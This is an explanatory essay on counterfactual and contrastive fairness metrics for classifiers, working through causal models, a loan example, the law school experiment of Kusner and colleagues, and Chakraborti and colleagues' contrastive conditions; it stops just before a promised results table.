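# Counterfactual and contrastive fairness metrics and the difficulty of applying them to deployed classifiers

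## Classifiers, protected attributes and how a counterfactual is computed

Counterfactual fairness and contrastive fairness are two standards for judging whether an automated decision discriminates against someone. A classifier is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have treated them the same had they belonged to another protected group, such as another race or sex. Contrastive fairness concerns whether it is fair that one person received a decision and another did not. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness mathematically in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) and tried it on predictions of students' success in law school. The standard is hard to apply to a system in use, largely because nobody can look up what would have happened to a person in another group. This has to be computed using assumptions about what race or sex causes.

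### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts people or texts into classes, such as approve or refuse, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. The score need not involve machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a classifier that uses body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and flags everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes, though not very accurately. A lender's score more often comes from a learning algorithm that searches the records of past borrowers for combinations of features that were associated with repayment. In the formulas below, X stands for a person's recorded features, A for the protected attribute, and Ŷ for the classifier's decision, with 1 for the favourable one.

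A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law or some other rule bars as a basis for the decision. In the United States, protected attributes include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, but the exact set depends on the statute, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125. Mathematics doesn't determine which attributes are protected, and Kusner and colleagues take the choice as given.

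### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The easiest way to obey such a rule is to remove the protected attribute from the model's inputs. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it for credit-scoring models in American consumer credit.

Even after the protected attribute is removed from the data, the remaining columns often carry information about it. A recorded feature that does this is called a proxy. Some proxies, such as the first name on a résumé, are strong on their own. Others are weak individually but strong together, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example.

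Weak proxies can identify group membership much more accurately together than alone. In the synthetic data of *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, each proxy differs between the two groups by half a standard deviation. If such a feature is normally distributed in both groups, someone comparing one member of each group on that feature alone can tell which is which about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ten independent features of this kind, the figure rises to about 87%.

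Real credit records can fall near the bottom of that range. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports a best result of 0.65 on the same scale for predicting gender from credit data, which is only a little better than chance. Age contributed most to the prediction, followed by marital status. The paper counts both as sensitive, so some of the information about gender came from other sensitive attributes. But the credit limit and a billed amount, the two most influential features for the credit score, also carried information about gender, and a lender can hardly drop them.

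Stanford's course text compares two models using a simulated population of 5,000 people. The first model received the protected attribute, each person's underlying ability to repay, and a proxy that behaves like a ZIP code in a segregated city. Its average predictions for the two groups differed by 10.5 percentage points. The second model received only the proxy, and the gap grew to 14.7 points. Because the second model lost both the protected attribute and the measure of ability to repay, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two omissions. Still, the second model's predictions differed by group even though it did not receive the protected attribute.

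Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs can create a disparity where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but for reasons unrelated to their driving, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. A car insurer that prices on colour alone therefore overcharges that group. If the insurer's model also takes race as an input, it can subtract the part of the colour preference that goes with race, and the remainder is evidence of aggression. In a linear version of the example, this correction is exact.

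### Demographic parity and individual fairness

If the list of inputs settles so little, one has to look at the decisions. Demographic parity is the condition that each protected group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The left side is the share of favourable decisions among people with A = 0, and the right side is the share among people with A = 1. Checking the condition only requires counting the decisions in each group. Stanford MSE 125 does this for COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among 5,278 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 57.6% of the Black defendants and 33.1% of the White defendants were classed as medium or high risk, so the score fails the condition by a wide margin. A classifier can also satisfy the condition despite careless selection in one group. *Classification* gives the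 example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, so parity holds, but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The careless choices later make the second group look worse at the job.

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, write it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

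Here M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the classifier gives person x each possible decision, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purposes of the decision. With the simplest choice of D, if d is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The condition therefore depends heavily on d. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it.

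Anyone who uses the formula must supply a judgement about whether, for example, a woman who earns 35,000 is similar to a man who earns 45,000. One way to argue for that judgement is to give a causal account of how the two incomes came about.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has an equation for each recorded variable that gives its value in terms of its causes and background variables. Background variables are unrecorded factors, such as talent or family connections, that make two people with the same recorded causes differ. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) trace the framework to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and list its four parts: the background variables U, the recorded variables V, the equations F, and a probability distribution over U, which describes how common each combination of background factors is in the population.

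The equations have a causal direction. Writing income as a function of sex means that a change in sex would change income, which is a much stronger claim than that the two are correlated. It does not mean that a change in income would change sex, even though the equation could be rearranged to solve for sex.

A causal model includes a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A descendant of the protected attribute is any variable that the attribute influences, directly or through other variables. If sex influences occupation and occupation influences income, both are descendants of sex. Descendants and proxies overlap, but not every proxy is a descendant. A mother's race gives a good deal of information about her child's race, so it is a proxy, but it is not a descendant because the arrow runs from mother to child.

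### The three steps, worked on a loan

The following example is invented for illustration, and nobody estimated its equation from data. Let A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men, and let income in thousands be

X = 50 − 10A + U

The causal graph has one arrow, from sex to income (X), and U stands for everything else that affects income. A lender approves a loan when X ≥ 44 and does not use sex as an input.

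A woman earns 35 and the lender refuses her. Pearl's three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt, show what would have happened if she had been a man.

1. **Abduction.** Use the record to work out the background variables. From 35 = 50 − 10 + U it follows that U = −5.
2. **Action.** Replace whatever determined the protected attribute with the new value, A = 0. Leave the other equations alone.
3. **Prediction.** Run the equations again with the same U. Her income becomes 50 − 0 − 5 = 45.

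The result is her counterfactual record, meaning the data she would have had if the protected attribute had been different. It shows an income of 45, and the lender would have approved. The answer is about her, because she keeps her own U. A typical man with U = 0 earns 50; she would have earned 45, since whatever holds her income five thousand below that of a typical woman is still there. (Whether it makes sense to "set" someone's sex at all is a separate dispute.)

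*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) applies the same steps to a case that recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority's classifier predicts fraud from income, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The example assumes that income equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a background term. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his background term is 0.2, and as an immigrant he would have had an income of 0.7. The classifier gives Bob a 0.2 probability of fraud based on his actual income. To pass the fairness test, it must give a similarly low probability for Bob as an immigrant with an income of 0.7. Valério and colleagues add that a different graph or equation would have produced a different income.

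Abduction yields a single value for U only when the record contains enough information to determine it. Suppose the lender's file records only that a woman earns less than 40, so her U is below 0. Suppose also, for this calculation and the next, that U is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10 in the population, regardless of sex. Among women with such a file, U is spread evenly from −10 to 0. As men they would have earned between 40 and 50, and the 60% whose U is at least −6 would have reached the threshold of 44. The counterfactual is therefore a probability of 0.6. Kusner and colleagues' definition covers this general case. Abduction updates the distribution of U using the record, and prediction uses the updated distribution to calculate the probability of each decision.

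### One person's counterfactual and the average effect

Under the same assumption about U, the lender approves 80% of men and 30% of women. Being a woman therefore lowers the approval rate by 50 percentage points on average, although no individual woman experiences that average effect. The table shows the model's calculations for four women.

| U | Income as a woman | Decision | Income as a man | Decision |
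|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 32 | refuse | 42 | refuse |
| −5 | 35 | refuse | 45 | approve |
| 3 | 43 | refuse | 53 | approve |
| 6 | 46 | approve | 56 | approve |

A change of sex would change the decision for the half of the women whose U lies from −6 up to 4. It would not change the decision for the other half, though being female still lowers each woman's income by ten thousand. Because effects can differ between individuals in this way, Carey and Wu distinguish the average effect over a whole population, the average within a subgroup that shares some recorded features, and the effect on one individual. Individual effects can also cancel in an average. If a change of sex would turn ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals, the average effect is zero even though twenty decisions would change. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens for any one person, so no dataset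 contains an individual effect.

The term "counterfactual explanation", which appears in the subtitle of *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, can be confused with the counterfactuals used in fairness metrics. A counterfactual explanation describes what a person could change to get a different decision. For the woman who earns 35, the explanation is that she would have been approved with nine thousand more in income. Producing it requires the lender's threshold but no causal model of income, and it leaves her sex unchanged. A man earning 35 would get the same explanation.

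## What counterfactual fairness requires of a classifier

The lender in the loan example never sees an applicant's sex, yet it refuses a woman whom it would have approved as a man. The definition that Kusner and colleagues gave in 2017 turns this comparison into a condition on the classifier. A classifier Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

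for every decision y and every other value a′ that the protected attribute can take.

Both sides of the equation condition on the same person's actual record, shown after the bar, which is used only to infer the background variables U (the abduction step). The subscript A←a′ means the classifier receives her counterfactual record for the value a′. On the left, the attribute keeps its actual value, so the left side is the actual probability of decision y. For the woman who earns 35, the probability of approval is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and one such person is enough for the lender to fail.

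The condition does not require accuracy. A lender that refuses everybody satisfies it, and so does one that decides by lottery. In a lottery, the probability of approval is the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds, even though separate draws in each might give different decisions. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the two decisions to match with certainty. They kept the looser one, partly because it is unclear whether adding pure chance is unfair to anyone.

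The definition does not require a lender to treat a man and a woman with the same file alike. A woman earning 45 has U = 5 and a man earning 45 has U = −5. Because they differ in the background variables, a counterfactually fair lender may well approve her and refuse him. An auditor who compared men and women on equal incomes would then find a disparity in a rule that satisfies the definition. The definition is not a comparison of group rates either. Silva, one of its co-authors, argues this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* (2024), though others dispute how much it differs from demographic parity.

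### Using only what the attribute does not influence

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to build the classifier on variables that the protected attribute does not influence. Kusner and colleagues prove as a lemma that Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it is a function of non-descendants of A.

The proof applies the three steps of abduction, action and prediction to any variable W that is not a descendant of A. Abduction gives a distribution for U, which is the same on both sides of the definition. Action changes A and leaves the other equations alone. Prediction then computes W from its causes and its own background variables. None of those causes can be A or a descendant of A, because W would then be a descendant too. W is therefore unchanged, and so is anything computed only from non-descendants of A.

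Few recorded variables qualify, because race and sex are present from birth and a lender's or college's file consists almost entirely of things that came later, such as schooling, jobs, income and address. Age might qualify, but it is often a protected attribute itself.

The lemma also permits some variables that seem like they should be excluded. For example, a college could use the race of an applicant's mother and still satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list of protected attributes is then incomplete, because it should normally include the causes of any attribute on it.

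### Three levels of assumption

The background variables U are by construction not descendants of the protected attribute, so any function of them is counterfactually fair, but they are not recorded in any dataset. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption a modeller can make, each stronger than the last.

- **Level 1.** Use only recorded non-descendants. The modeller has to know which variables come causally after the attribute, and nothing else.
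- **Level 2.** Postulate unrecorded variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded ones with some randomness. A record then yields a range of plausible values for U.
- **Level 3.** Assume that each recorded variable is fully determined, for instance as a function of its causes plus an error term. Subtracting the function from the recorded value leaves the error term, which becomes an input. The loan equation is a model of this kind.

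Stronger assumptions let the predictor extract more information from the same record. The training procedure, which Kusner and colleagues call FairLearning, takes the causal model as given.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U that are plausible given the person's record.
2. Replace the person's row with several copies, one for each drawn value.
3. Fit a predictor of the recorded outcome Y that takes as inputs only U and the recorded non-descendants.

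For each new applicant, the program uses the applicant's record to draw values of U, runs the predictor on each value and reports the average. It therefore always uses sex or race to infer U, though the fitted predictor never receives it directly.

### The red car and the repaired lender

Kusner and colleagues' red-car example shows what the attribute is doing in that calculation. Let X be a driver's preference for red cars, A the racial group, U aggressiveness and Y the accident rate, with

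X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer that fits a straight line from X to Y arrives at the prediction λX, where

λ = βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U)).

If α, β, γ and the variance of U are all 1 and the two groups are the same size, the variance of A is 0.25 and λ = 0.8. A driver from the group that likes red cars has an X one unit higher than the same driver would have had in the other group, so their predicted accident rate is 0.8 higher, although the true rate would have been the same.

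If the insurer fits the line to X and A together, least squares gives

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

or simply X − A with the numbers above. The term in A cancels the part of X that came from race, so the prediction is counterfactually fair.

That repair works only because race has no influence on accidents in the example. Kusner and colleagues give another example in which a university predicts students' later success, and discrimination makes success depend on gender: Y = γU + ηA. The same regression now reproduces γU + ηA, so the prediction changes by η when gender changes. Giving a model the protected attribute removes the distortion in the proxy, but it also lets the model learn any effect the attribute has on the outcome. The modeller has to compute U first and then predict from U alone.

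For the lender, this means deciding on

U = X − 50 + 10A.

No single income threshold can satisfy counterfactual fairness, unless it approves everyone or no one, because being a woman lowers every woman's income by ten. Suppose the lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants and wants to keep approving 55% of them. With U spread evenly from −10 to 10, it should approve anyone with U of at least −1, which means an income of at least 49 for men and 39 for women. The lender needs each applicant's sex to apply this rule, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act keeps sex out of American consumer credit models.

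The woman who earns 35 is still refused. Her U is −5, and as a man earning 45 she would now be refused too. Counterfactual fairness requires the same decision in both worlds but doesn't specify which decision. A man earning 48 is now refused, and a woman earning 40 is now approved. Anyone who thinks repayment depends on income, whatever its source, will want to know how much worse this makes the lending decisions.

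### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT) and college grade average (GPA). They could not use Level 1 because they believed that race and sex influence both LSAT and GPA. At Level 2, they assumed that a single unrecorded variable, knowledge, is independent of race and sex and influences LSAT, GPA and the first-year average. At Level 3, they predicted LSAT and GPA from race and sex, and used the differences between the actual and predicted scores as inputs.

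They trained on 80% of the students and measured the root mean square error (RMSE) on the rest, which is a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | Inputs to the final predictor | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | leftover parts of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

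Kusner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, and in absolute terms it is, but none of these models predicts first-year grades well, so there was little accuracy to lose. Two later reruns included a constant predictor, which gives every student the same grade. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports errors of 0.952 for the constant predictor, 0.896 for the full model and 0.932 for a predictor of Kusner's type, so the fair predictor kept only about a third of the full model's advantage over the constant one. In *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024), the corresponding errors were 0.940, 0.883 and 0.904, so it kept nearly two thirds. There it also had a lower error than the unaware model, the reverse of the 2017 result. With a range this narrow, I would not read much into any single ranking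 of the methods.

The fairness test deserves more caution than the accuracy figures. Nobody has data on the grades a Black student would have earned as a white student, so Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true and fitted it to the survey. They used it to generate artificial students, once with their original race and sex and once with these changed, and compared the predictions for the two versions. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made almost no difference, because the fitted model linked sex only very weakly to GPA and LSAT.

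Kusner and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method was bound to do well in a simulation built on its own assumptions. They answer that researchers usually assess causal methods by simulation, and that checking the causal model is a separate task. This is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but the experiment provides no evidence that knowledge is independent of race or that any actual student's prediction was fair.

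### Measuring how far a classifier falls short

The definition is all or nothing, while an auditor usually wants to know how badly a classifier fails. The basic quantity is the counterfactual effect, the classifier's output on a person's counterfactual record minus its output on the actual one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average its size over everyone, ignoring the sign, and call the result the total effect:

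TE = E[ |Ŷ_{A=a} − Ŷ_{A=a′}| ]

Because the total effect ignores sign, effects in opposite directions don't cancel. Under the original lending rule, changing an applicant's sex would gain approval for half the women and lose it for half the men. With equal numbers of women and men, the signed effects average to zero, but the total effect is 0.5.

*CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) presents a software library from Amazon that divides the gap between two groups' average predictions into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The direct effect comes from the attribute itself, the indirect effect runs through variables that the attribute influences, and the spurious effect comes from common causes of the attribute and the prediction. For a model that used race to predict law school grades, the average prediction was 0.978 higher for white students than for Black students, with 0.554 of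 this direct and 0.429 indirect. Yet the library's individual-level score for the same model was 0.001, which counts as fair.

Mahajan takes this to illustrate that fairness can differ between individuals and groups. The numbers are hard to reconcile, though, because the analysis assumes no common causes, so the average individual effect should equal the gap between the groups. When Mahajan left race out of the model, changing a Black student's race to white raised the predicted grade by 0.50. The unaware model was therefore the less fair one here, the opposite of the result in the 2017 simulation.

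For yes-or-no decisions, the switch rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of people whose decision changes when the counterfactual record replaces their own. Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The Matrix Reloaded*, sort people into a two-by-two table of actual and counterfactual decisions, the counterfactual confusion matrix. Valério and colleagues use two rates from it:

- Positive switch rate = people who go from refusal to approval, divided by all people refused.
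- Negative switch rate = people who go from approval to refusal, divided by all people approved.

In the loan example, again with equal numbers of men and women, the overall switch rate is 50%, because a quarter of all applicants are women who would gain approval and a quarter are men who would lose it. The lender refuses 45% of applicants and approves 55%, so the positive switch rate is 25/45, or about 56%, and the negative one is 25/55, or about 45%. Separate rates for each sex are more informative. They show that 71% of refused women would have been approved as men, while no refused man would have been approved as a woman.

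A switch rate is only as reliable as the counterfactual records used to compute it. Pinto and colleagues create these records by moving each person to the same relative position in the other group, rather than by using a structural causal model. For example, a woman with high testosterone for a woman becomes a man with high testosterone for a man. The resulting rate may differ from one computed from causal equations.

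Switch rates also miss changes that don't cross the threshold. The woman with U = −8 would have earned 42 instead of 32, but the lender refuses her either way. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of reporting the average error between actual and counterfactual predictions. The definition requires two probability distributions to be equal, and the distance between individual predictions is only a proxy for that. For example, two independent lottery draws at even odds disagree half the time, although their distributions are identical. Kher and colleagues therefore compare the distributions.

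### What fairness costs in accuracy

Zhou and colleagues worked out the smallest possible loss of accuracy under two assumptions: U is independent of the protected attribute, and a person's record determines U exactly. Start with the most accurate predictor available, φ*, which may be unfair. Apply it to the person's actual record and to the counterfactual record, and average the two results, weighting each by its group's share of the population:

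φ_CF(x, a) = P(A = a)·φ*(x, a) + P(A = a′)·φ*(x′, a′)

Here x′ is the counterfactual version of x. The result is fair because starting from x′ instead gives the same two terms in the opposite order. Zhou and colleagues prove that no perfectly fair predictor has lower error, measured by either squared distance or cross-entropy, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happened.

For squared error, the unavoidable extra loss is

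Var(A) · E_U[ (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])² ].

Suppose people with a given U repay with probability 0.6 if they are women and 0.8 if they are men, and the groups are equally large. The fair prediction is 0.7 for both. It is off by 0.1 for each group, which adds 0.01 to the squared error, matching the formula: 0.25 × 0.2². In the red-car example the extra error is zero, because race makes no difference to accidents once aggressiveness is fixed. The extra error from requiring fairness depends on how much the attribute still matters to the outcome among people with the same background variables.

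These results assume that the counterfactual record is correct. If the estimated record is off by at most ε, and φ* changes by at most L per unit of change in the record, the total effect can reach Lε. A small error in the causal model therefore has limited consequences if the predictor is smooth.

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college with a limited number of places, whose decision makers all value graduates but differ in how much they value diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them would prefer another policy that fills no more places. They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is dominated in this sense, so the college could have had both more graduates and a more diverse class.

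In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, where the college sees only race and a test score, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit by lottery, with the same chance for everyone. The applicant with the best chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average over all the records that applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every term does, so if any test score is possible in the counterfactual world, everyone in the other group also has the maximum chance. The same argument, starting from the other group, shows that everyone in the first group has it too. If the file also contained age, and race had no influence on age, the college could admit by age but still not by test score.

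This is consistent with the lemma, by which any function of U is fair, because a college can decide only on what it sees. If a record leaves U uncertain, an estimate of U is a function of race and test score, so the lottery argument applies to it too. The argument doesn't apply to the repaired lender, because its model shifts every woman's income by exactly ten. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that when the attribute changes the score by a constant, group thresholds that differ by that constant are fair, but they expect such constant effects to be rare in practice. A modeller who assumes one at Level 3 gets a usable classifier, but its usefulness depends on that assumption.

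Defenders of counterfactual fairness reply that accuracy on the recorded outcomes is the wrong measure when those outcomes are biased. Arrest records, an example from Kusner and colleagues, partly reflect where the police patrol, so a predictor that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces the patrol pattern.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) covers the case where the protected attribute and the outcome are associated in the training data only because of how people got into the data. For instance, a bank may have repayment records only for people who chose to borrow from it, and that choice may depend on both their finances and their race. The paper proves that, under its conditions, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the skewed data is also the most accurate predictor of any kind in a population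 without the skew, so the apparent loss of accuracy from requiring fairness is due to the sample.

The theorem does not cover the arrest records, because their labels are wrong. Anthis and Veitch say that no straightforward conditions guarantee the same result in that case. The theorem also does not help when the outcome is recorded correctly but discrimination changed it. If women repay less often because employers underpay them, a fair lender will lose money on some loans that a more accurate one would have refused. Kusner and colleagues discuss loans to women whose businesses suffer because customers unfairly avoid them. They concede that it may sound unfair to make banks lend at a rate that does not match the businesses' chances of success, even if the owners are not to blame for their poorer chances. They hope that fair lending will gradually reduce this discrimination by helping more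 women's businesses succeed, but they do not estimate how large the effect would be.

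## What contrastive fairness requires when two people are compared

Someone who is denied a job or a loan often calls the decision unfair by comparison with another person, such as the colleague who got the post or a husband with a higher credit limit. Counterfactual fairness does not cover this comparison, because it depends only on her actual record and her own counterfactual record. Contrastive fairness is a standard for comparing the two people. Chakraborti, Patra and Noble proposed it in a preprint, *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), and followed it with a shorter journal letter of the same title (2020).

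### Contrastive explanation

Contrastive fairness borrows from the philosophy of explanation. Several philosophers have argued that "why did this happen?" is usually short for "why did this happen rather than that?", so the right answer depends on the alternative. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells an example from the philosopher Garfinkel. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton reportedly said he did it because that's where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed anything at all.

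Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Hesslow, another philosopher, gives the example of a barn fire. Oxygen, dry hay and a lit cigarette all contributed to the fire, but other barns also contain oxygen and dry hay, so the cigarette explains why this barn burned and the others did not.

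Miller applies the idea to classifiers. If a program labels a picture a bee rather than a fly, a good explanation mentions the sting and the four wings. It leaves out the six legs, which also contributed to the label, because flies have six legs too.

The alternative can be imaginary or real. A user who asks why the program called a picture a bee rather than a fly is imagining a different output for one picture. A user who asks why it called this picture a bee and the previous one a fly has two actual outputs to compare. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller uses, distinguish contrasts within one object, between two objects, and within one object at two times. Chakraborti and colleagues turn these into questions about fairness:

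- **D-contrast:** Is it fair that this person received decision d rather than d′?
- **I-contrast:** Is it fair that this person received d while another person received d′?
- **T-contrast:** Is it fair that this person received d at one time and d′ at another?

In one example, an employer uses a program to assign staff to offices. A new employee asks for London, but the program sends her elsewhere. The D-contrast is between the office she got and the one she wanted. If a colleague with the same duties gets London and she suspects that race played a part, the I-contrast is between her assignment and her colleague's. If the program first places an employee in London and later moves her out, the T-contrast is between her earlier and later assignments.

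For the D-contrast, Chakraborti and colleagues require the classifier to be counterfactually fair to that person and to have assigned a higher probability to the decision she received than to the alternative. The journal letter develops only the question about two people.

### The six conditions for two people

Suppose person i received decision d and person j received d′. Write pᵢ(y) for the probability that the classifier gives decision y for person i, and pᵢ(y; a) for the same probability after the three steps of abduction, action and prediction have set that person's protected attribute to a. The two people's actual attributes are aᵢ and aⱼ. In this notation, the letter's conditions are:

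1. pᵢ(y; a) = pᵢ(y) for every decision y and every value a
2. pⱼ(y; a) = pⱼ(y) for every decision y and every value a
3. pᵢ(d) > pᵢ(d′)
4. pⱼ(d′) > pⱼ(d)
5. pᵢ(d; aⱼ) > pᵢ(d′; aⱼ)
6. pⱼ(d′; aᵢ) > pⱼ(d; aᵢ)

The first two conditions require counterfactual fairness for each person. The next two require that each person received the more probable decision. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a check that the decisions "make sense". The last two repeat that check after giving each person the other's protected attribute.

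The last two conditions are redundant. Condition 1 holds for every value of the attribute, so it holds for aⱼ, which gives pᵢ(d; aⱼ) = pᵢ(d) and pᵢ(d′; aⱼ) = pᵢ(d′). Substituting these into condition 3 produces condition 5. The same substitution for person j turns condition 4 into condition 6.

The test therefore amounts to counterfactual fairness for each person, plus a requirement that each received the decision the model scored higher. Each of the four remaining conditions involves probabilities for only one person, so an auditor could check the two people separately.

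Philosophers have had a similar argument about explanation. Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions are not a distinct kind of question. Lipton replied that people need to know much less to answer the contrastive question. Someone who knows that an insect has four wings can explain why a program classified it as a bee rather than a fly, without knowing all the other features that led to that classification.

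*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) recounts that Miller's formal definition of contrastive explanation is equivalent to one that combines ordinary explanations of the two outcomes. But the combined definition still separately requires the two explanations to differ in the value of every variable they cite. The six fairness conditions have no such requirement. They guarantee that the two people's probabilities differ, but they don't require anyone to identify the reason for the difference or check that it is relevant to the job.

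Chakraborti and colleagues begin by asking how to ensure that decisions rest on merit, but their conditions for contrastive fairness do not include merit. An employer could hire only people born in even-numbered months and still meet these conditions, provided that race and sex have no influence on birth month.

The repaired lender from the loan example also passes, although it approves a woman earning 40,000 and refuses a man earning 48,000. If he asks why she got the loan, the answer is that she earns as much as a typical woman, while he earns 2,000 less than a typical man. Whether he should accept this depends on the equation in which being a woman lowers income by 10,000, and the six conditions presuppose that equation.

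### A margin between the two scores

If a classifier compares a score with a threshold, its decision on a given record is certain. That decision has probability 1, so conditions 3 and 4 hold automatically. Chakraborti and colleagues write of a "probability score", so the probabilities in these conditions are presumably the scores before the threshold is applied.

On that reading, a yes-or-no decision passes only if the successful person scores above 0.5 and the unsuccessful one below 0.5. This test can suit a lender with enough money for everyone who qualifies, but it works badly for an employer with one post, who may have to turn away a good applicant because a better one applied.

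The preprint has a further condition that does compare the two people. If both employees want to work in London, Chakraborti and colleagues ask, why not send them both there? Their answer is that the person who got the better decision must have scored higher for it by some margin λ:

pᵢ(d; a) − pⱼ(d; b) > λ

This must hold for every way of giving each person either of the two people's attributes, so a and b can each be aᵢ or aⱼ. The table applies both tests to one applicant who gets a post and another who does not. The scores are invented, λ is 0.2, and changing the protected attribute does not change any score.

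| Successful applicant's score | Rejected applicant's score | Six conditions | Margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | pass | pass |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | pass | fail |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | fail | pass |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | fail | pass |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | fail | fail |

In the second row, the choice between two nearly equal applicants satisfies the six conditions. The choice in the third row fails them because the unsuccessful applicant's own score favoured hiring, even though most people would find the choice easy to defend. In the last row, two applicants who both score 0.8 compete for one post, and the decision fails both tests whoever gets it. Tossing a coin between them would fail too, though it's hard to think of a fairer method.

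The margin is more informative when the classifier is not counterfactually fair. Suppose a man scores 0.8 and would have scored 0.6 as a woman, while a woman scores 0.3 and would have scored 0.5 as a man. Sex changes both scores, so the classifier fails the first two conditions. But he outscores her in all four combinations of these scores. The gap is smallest, at 0.1, when he is scored as a woman and she is scored as a man. She can conclude that sex affected her score but did not determine which of them came first. The choice passes if λ is 0.05 but fails if λ is 0.2.

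Chakraborti and colleagues leave the size of λ to whoever applies the test. Choosing it, like choosing the distance measure in individual fairness, requires a judgement from outside the mathematics. They also suggest, but do not require, checking a margin for the less desirable decision as extra support. For yes-or-no decisions this check is identical to the first, because if one person's probability of being hired is 0.3 higher, their probability of being rejected is 0.3 lower. The published version, a journal letter, omits the margin and so has no condition that compares the two people.

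### When the decision changes over time

For the T-contrast, the preprint requires the classifier to be counterfactually fair to the person throughout. The classifier must also have scored the first decision higher on the earlier record and the second decision higher on the later one. This makes sense if the program stayed the same and the person's record changed.

Companies also retrain their classifiers. Suppose new training data lower an employee's score for London from 0.6 to 0.4 while her file stays the same. The preprint's formulas contain only one classifier, so they require London to score both higher and lower than the other office on the same record, which is impossible. An auditor could avoid the contradiction by using the old model for the old decision and the new model for the new one. But then the change in decision passes the fairness test whenever both models are counterfactually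 fair, even if the retraining was careless.

Miller's earlier treatment handles this case better because it allows the two situations to have different models as well as different inputs. One of Miller's examples is an updated learning system. An employer could then tell the employee that the program had changed but nothing about her had. The preprint's formulas also fail to account for aging, because they let a person's record change over time but hold the protected attribute fixed.

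### The law school table

Both versions of *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* report one experiment, which uses the same law school survey as the 2017 work on counterfactual fairness. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that a new standard is needed because counterfactual fairness is "population based". But Kusner and colleagues had stressed that counterfactual fairness is defined at the individual level, as its formula shows.

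A better argument in the preprint concerns the causal model. After-hours access to a library might be unrelated to race and sex across all students, yet in some communities a student's sex may determine whether she can go out in the evening. A linear model with separate effects for race and sex would not capture this. This is a reasonable criticism of the equations for the law school data, but contrastive fairness also relies on counterfactuals from a causal model, so the same mistake would affect it.

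The results table compares four models under the label "average accuracy (%)". The right-hand column gives the root mean square errors that Kusner and colleagues reported for the first three.

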